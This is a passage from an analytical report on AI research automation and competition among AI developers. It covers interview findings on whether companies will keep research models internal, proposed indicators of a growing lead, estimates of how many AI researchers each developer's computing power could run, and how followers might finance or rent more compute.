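Companies have other reasons to keep information private, so the deletions do not prove that Anthropic has a large advantage. But if Anthropic's explanation for them is true, any advantage it has consists at least partly of knowledge, because a developer whose advantage was having more machines could describe them in full without losing it. A departing employee could take that knowledge to a rival.

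### What researchers expect companies to keep

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers whether companies would release AI that could meaningfully contribute to developing leading models. They held the interviews in August and September 2025, before any of the developers' figures above came out. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were in universities, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

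Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on what governments did. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve these systems for their own use. The two counts are difficult to reconcile, but internal use was the most common expectation in both.

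The most common reason for not selling the model, raised in 12 interviews, was that doing so would help competitors. Scarce computing power came up in ten. One researcher who had left a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make selling it to customers a poor use of it. Security, including the risk of distillation, came up in six. A doctoral student expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

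Ten interviews included the opposite argument, that companies need revenue and investment too much to withhold a good product. A startup founder thought people overestimate the chance of secrecy because laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing sales. A researcher at a leading company argued that AI developers know little about other industries and would earn more by selling to people who do. Three interviewees doubted that a secret advantage would last, because departing staff or spies could reveal it, or rivals could make the same discovery.

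The interviewees gave opinions about incentives, and they were not a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who accepted, ten of whom they had found through professional contacts and recommendations from other interviewees. People who agree to talk for an hour about AI improving itself may also take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do. The reasons interviewees gave are therefore more useful than the percentages who held each view. Some expected competition to make developers hide their best models, while others expected it to force developers to sell them.

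### Shared acceleration or a growing lead

The published figures are consistent with automation leaving the developers' ranking mostly unchanged. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all automating at about the same time, with similar models and for similar tasks. OpenAI announced its research intern in the same month that Anthropic published its index. If each developer has its own AI researchers, none of them can pull far ahead through AI labour alone, just as none could by hiring a few hundred more engineers.

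At present speeds, a modest difference in automation would also matter little. Suppose AI makes the leader's research 1.9 times as fast as the old threefold yearly pace, and the follower's 1.7 times as fast. If spillovers halve the gap every four months, as in the earlier leakage example, the leader would end up with only about 11% more algorithmic efficiency than the follower, a lead of less than three weeks.

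The developers' published figures are not comparable, because Anthropic reports a share of tasks, OpenAI the growth in a share of computing power, and Google a share of code. All three figures could be true even if one developer's researchers were twice as effective as another's. A small internal advantage could also have begun to grow without appearing in any public ranking.

That advantage would keep growing only if, as in Burtsev's model, each developer's own advances helped it much more than its rival's advances did. If the leader's research ran at five times the old pace and the follower's at three times, the same leakage would leave the leader with 2.9 times the follower's efficiency but still only 2.3 months ahead.

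Present evidence fits shared acceleration in 2026 better than an unbounded lead for one developer. Several developers demonstrably have research agents, the best estimate of the speed-up is about twofold, and people still choose the problems. The evidence on whether this will continue is much weaker, because it comes mostly from one company and because METR's key evidence on what might slow the acceleration is secret.

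### Indicators that would tell them apart

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators, a few of which would help show whether a lead is growing if developers reported them separately. The paper suggests combining some figures across the industry to protect commercial secrets. A combined figure could show that AI research had accelerated, but not whether one company was responsible.

Algorithmic efficiency, measured each year for both training and running models, is the most direct indicator. It should rise at similar rates everywhere if automation is shared, so a developer whose efficiency grows faster for several quarters probably has a private advantage. However, some methods save more computing power in larger training runs, so a developer that only bought more chips might appear to have better researchers.

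How developers divide computing power between internal use and customers would show which of them are using AI for research. If one developer moved computing power from customers to its own AI agents and its rivals did not, it would be building a workforce that those rivals could not hire or rent. Weak sales could also cause this shift. Companies regard this information as highly sensitive because it reveals their resources and priorities.

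A third indicator is the capital share of research spending:

$$\frac{\text{computing costs of research}}{\text{all research costs}} \times 100.$$

A developer that spent $8 billion on computing power and $2 billion on researchers and everything else would have a capital share of 80%. The share could rise because AI is replacing people, or equally because the developer is training larger models or paying more for chips.

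The number of human researchers at a developer is easy to count but can be a misleading measure of how far it has automated its research. People may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, so a developer close to full automation might still be hiring. A growing gap in performance between researchers who use AI well and those who don't would be an earlier sign of automation than a falling headcount. If a developer cut its research staff and its efficiency kept rising, its rivals could no longer expect to catch up by recruiting from it.

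The paper also recommends experiments in which people, AI agents and mixed teams attempt the same research tasks. Developers could extend these experiments by testing both their best internal model and the best model any company sells. The difference in results would measure the advantage a rival could not buy. None of the published figures measures this.

All of these indicators could miss a sudden change. If one human task, such as choosing a research direction, were holding back the rest, automating it could speed up research greatly while barely changing the share of work that AI does. A developer at 95% automation might therefore be far behind one at 100%, even though the two figures are close.

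Anthropic plans to let several independent organisations work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk teams', and monitor figures such as its automation index. If the same organisations had equal access to OpenAI and Google, they could measure all three companies in the same way. They could then protect the companies' secrets by reporting only whether the differences between the companies were growing.

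## Whether rivals can buy the computing power that AI researchers need

Automating research makes progress depend less on the supply of people and more on the supply of computing power. An AI researcher uses computing power whenever it reads, thinks or writes code, and it usually needs much more to test its ideas. A follower could therefore have research agents as good as the leader's and still fall behind because it has too few machines to run them. But it can order more machines, which it can't do with a model that the leader keeps in-house.

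### How many AI researchers one developer could run

In late 2025, OpenAI had enough machines for about 7 million AI workers, according to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. Epoch AI started with the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI's machines for running models could produce, about 19 trillion a day, and then estimated in two ways how many tokens make up a person's working day.

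People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But on programming tasks from METR, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

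Chan and colleagues used Epoch AI's method for their estimate of "at least millions" of top researchers, so the two estimates do not independently confirm each other. They divided 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000, the average number of tokens that models used in attempts of up to eight hours at AI research tasks. The result is 20 million researchers, and they allowed for an error of about tenfold in either direction.

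An estimate based on memory, which agents need as well as processing speed, gives numbers of a similar size. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million leading-model agents at once. A developer with a tenth of that memory could run about 3 million to 17 million.

All these figures measure how much work the machines could do, not whether it would be good enough. Chan and colleagues assume AI that matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

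The estimates for OpenAI also count the machines that serve its customers, so the company would have to stop selling access to its models to run 7 million AI researchers. With only a tenth of those machines, it could still run 700,000, whereas a leading developer has a few thousand human researchers.

### Where research compute goes

Those AI researchers would soon run short of chips for experiments. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. OpenAI used 44% of this to run models, which leaves about 600,000 H100s for research and training. That would be 200 each for 3,000 human researchers, but 7 million AI researchers would each get one chip for about two hours a day. A developer would probably do better to run far fewer AI researchers and give each one more computing power for experiments.

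Experiments already take most of the computing power that developers use for research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, artificial training data and other development work.

The 90% figure is approximate because it relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year was over and on guesses about individual models. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which puts the cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion. Even the higher cost would leave most of the $5 billion for other work. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese developers.

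The division of spending helps followers. Epoch AI points out that a competitor that learns what works can avoid most of the cost of discovering it. A competitor that knew exactly how to train OpenAI's 2024 models could have avoided spending much of the $5 billion.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this computing power now runs AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues looked for data on this share and found none. OpenAI has published how fast its share for internal coding grew, but not the share itself. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about once a month. If the share were 1% of research computing and doubled every month, it would reach 10% in a little over three months, so any published figure would soon be out of date.

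The only detailed breakdown of computing use is a forecast. *Compute Forecast*, a background paper for the AI 2027 scenario, predicts that the leading company will use 5% to 10% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. The experiments would then use three and a half to seven times as much computing power as the AI researchers themselves.

Spending shares also indicate how much a developer gains from more of one input. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its research budget efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company adds 1% more of that input. Suppose AI researchers take 10% of the budget. Doubling their number, with everything else fixed, would then raise research effort by only about 7%, because

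$$2^{0.1} \approx 1.07.$$

A leader would gain little from a huge AI workforce unless it also bought machines for experiments.

### What twice as much computing power is worth

Suppose two developers have equally good models and staff, but the leader has twice as many machines. The leader can then run twice as many AI researchers and give each one as many experiments as the follower does.

If research output is proportional to computing power, a leader with twice the follower's computing power progresses twice as fast. If both start with the same algorithmic efficiency and the follower triples its efficiency in a year, the leader improves ninefold and ends the year three times as efficient as the follower. If returns diminish, so that output rises only with the square root of computing power, the leader progresses 1.4 times as fast and ends the year 1.6 times as efficient as the follower.

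The next table adds spillovers that halve the log gap every four months, as in the earlier leakage example, and shows where the efficiency gap settles.

| How research output responds to compute | Follower triples its efficiency yearly | Both developers ten times as fast | Lead in time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| In proportion | 1.7-fold | 197-fold | 2.9 months |
| With the square root | 1.2-fold | 8.9-fold | 1.7 months |

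At today's pace, a follower with half the leader's machines can stay quite close. If automation made both developers ten times as fast but leakage did not speed up, the same shortage of machines would leave the follower far behind in capability, though by no more months than before. The size of this capability gap depends very heavily on how steeply returns diminish, and estimates of that are poor.

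The leader can also use its extra machines to train larger models. With 1.7 times the follower's efficiency and twice its training compute, the leader could train a model that the follower would need 3.4 times its current training compute to produce.

### Who has the machines

The differences in computing power between the largest American developers are mostly smaller than two to one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of them used in December 2025 for research, training and customers combined. The last column adds what is known about 2026, mostly from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

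| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 (90% interval) | In 2026 |
|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Planned to spend about $50 billion on compute |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | No separate figure |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Expanding through cloud contracts |
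| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | Planned a data centre of about 1.4 million |

OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much computing power as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI, since the estimated ranges for the two overlap.

The pattern is similar for electrical power. OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and one of its internal memos put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI reported in May that some outside forecasts gave each company 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would make them roughly equal.

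Counts of H100 equivalents measure only peak processing speed, so they may not show which developer can run the most agents. Epoch AI found that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A follower with newer chips may therefore be able to run more AI researchers than its count of H100 equivalents suggests.

Chinese developers are much further behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Because of American export restrictions, Chinese companies cannot simply buy the most advanced chips, which provide a large part of the leaders' computing power.

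American developers that trail the leader still have a large market from which to buy computing power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power, and the five developers in the table together probably used less than half. The rest served cloud customers, advertising systems, smaller developers and other kinds of AI.

The share of computing power left for rivals may shrink. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had a fifth of the world's computing power and quadrupled theirs each year while the total tripled, they would have two fifths after about two and a half years and four fifths within five. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that demand already exceeded supply, even though the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure that year. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% since the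 start of the year.

### Whether investors will fund a follower

A better AI model can earn its developer more revenue, which pays for more machines to help build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop and think it is obviously already operating inside AI companies. If the loop were strong enough, a leader could outspend its rivals by more each year.

If two developers spend the same share of their revenue on computing power, the leader's advantage in computing power grows only if it produces a larger advantage in revenue. Suppose the leader starts with twice as much computing power. If its better model earns it 2.3 times the follower's revenue, the ratio of their computing power rises to 2.3, and then to 2.7 if the same relationship holds in the next round. If the leader earns only 1.4 times as much, the ratio falls to 1.4 and then to 1.2.

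So far, the loop has not kept Anthropic behind OpenAI. In both 2024 and 2025, Anthropic spent a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing. Its spending has since grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, and reached an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four fifths of what OpenAI planned to spend in 2026, although OpenAI's rate by then was probably higher than its average for the year.

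Revenue followed the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), the two companies' combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, and Anthropic nearly closed the gap. Recent figures for each company are less certain. For example, Reuters attributed its July figure for Anthropic, more than $65 billion, to an unnamed source.

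Investors can also pay for machines before a follower has the revenue to buy them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres.

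Suppliers took on some of the risk. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest part of that debt pays 5.75% interest. Lenders also provided $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, but wanted 8.5%, partly because others are repaid first. Google gave similar support to the data centres, although its DeepMind division competes with Anthropic.

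Epoch AI concludes that funding is unlikely to be the immediate limit on leading developers' growth. The case shows that a strong follower can borrow far more than it earns. It is weaker evidence that a follower with disappointing sales could do the same, because investors were lending to one of the fastest-growing companies in history.

They were also lending to a company with a credible product. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, reports that OpenAI told investors it had far more computing power than Anthropic. Yet Axios, citing Bloomberg, reported weaker demand for OpenAI's shares because of its heavy spending, while Anthropic had been more disciplined. Investors evidently did not think that the developer with the most computing power was certain to win.

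Meta can pay for computing power without earning anything from AI models, because its advertising business is so profitable. It owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total, though in mid-2025 it was using roughly half of its AI computing power to choose posts and advertisements. Since late 2025 it has also signed large contracts to rent machines from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. But this source of money has limits too. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that infrastructure spending by Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

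xAI built its data centres quickly and then became part of SpaceX, which gave it a rich parent. In 2026, however, it agreed to rent the whole of its Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year, possibly well above the usual price.

The Colossus deal shows that a developer can buy computing power even from a competitor. It also suggests how a market in computing power could strengthen a leader. If the leader's model produces more revenue or research per chip, the leader can afford to pay more for chips. A follower that owns a data centre might then earn more by renting it to the leader than by using it, so even if investors kept the follower in business, its chips would be used for the leader's research.

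### What a follower can buy, and how soon

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI. At that price, a follower with 3 gigawatts would need about $114 billion of new data centres to match a leader with 6, though leasing them would spread the cost over several years.

A rival would also have to wait for its chips. AIMultiple lists three large orders for chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. OpenAI announced its order in October 2025, and the first deliveries were due nine to 15 months later, in the second half of 2026. Meta's wait for its first chips was four to ten months, and Anthropic's is five to 11. Full orders can take longer. Lenders expected to have paid out only about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for Anthropic's Google chips by summer 2027, more than a year and a half after Anthropic announced its expansion.

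At today's pace, waiting nine months for chips is a moderate handicap, since a leader that triples its efficiency every year improves about 2.3-fold in that time. At ten times today's pace, the leader would improve more than 3,000-fold by the same formula, though something would probably slow it before it got that far. Even so, a follower that ordered its chips after the acceleration began would get them too late. Competition through the chip market would therefore depend mostly on machines that rivals had installed or ordered beforehand.

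If automated research became valuable enough, rivals such as Google and Meta could move machines to it from cloud customers or advertising without waiting for new data centers. Google owns about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, so they would have to find someone willing to rent them more.

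Renting computing power also makes a developer dependent on its suppliers. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* reports that either side can end the Colossus contract with 90 days' notice. If so, SpaceX could take back a substantial amount of Anthropic's computing power and use it for its own models.

More machines can partly make up for a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues describe the AI workforce as the computing power that runs it, $K$, multiplied by an adjustment for quality:

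$$\text{AI workforce} = K \times e^{\gamma I}.$$

Here $I$ is the model's score on Epoch's index, and older studies imply that $\gamma$ is between 0.15 and 0.3. One extra point then has the same effect as 16% to 35% more machines. Having twice as many machines makes up for a model that scores about 2.3 to 4.6 points lower, and frontier models have recently improved by that much every two to four months.

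Falling costs support a similar conclusion. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, in a little over three months, a follower with half the leader's budget could afford as many AI researchers as the leader has now, and equally good ones, if it could build or buy the same model.

A larger gap in quality is much harder to make up for with more machines. A follower whose model is 8 points worse, the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, would need between 3.3 and 11 times as many machines as the leader. No developer in the table has that large an advantage in machines over OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Even that range may be too low, because it assumes that enough copies of a weaker model can do the work of a better one. Chan and colleagues warn that even a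 very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If the leader's model can find ideas that the follower's never would, the follower has to improve its model before more machines will help.
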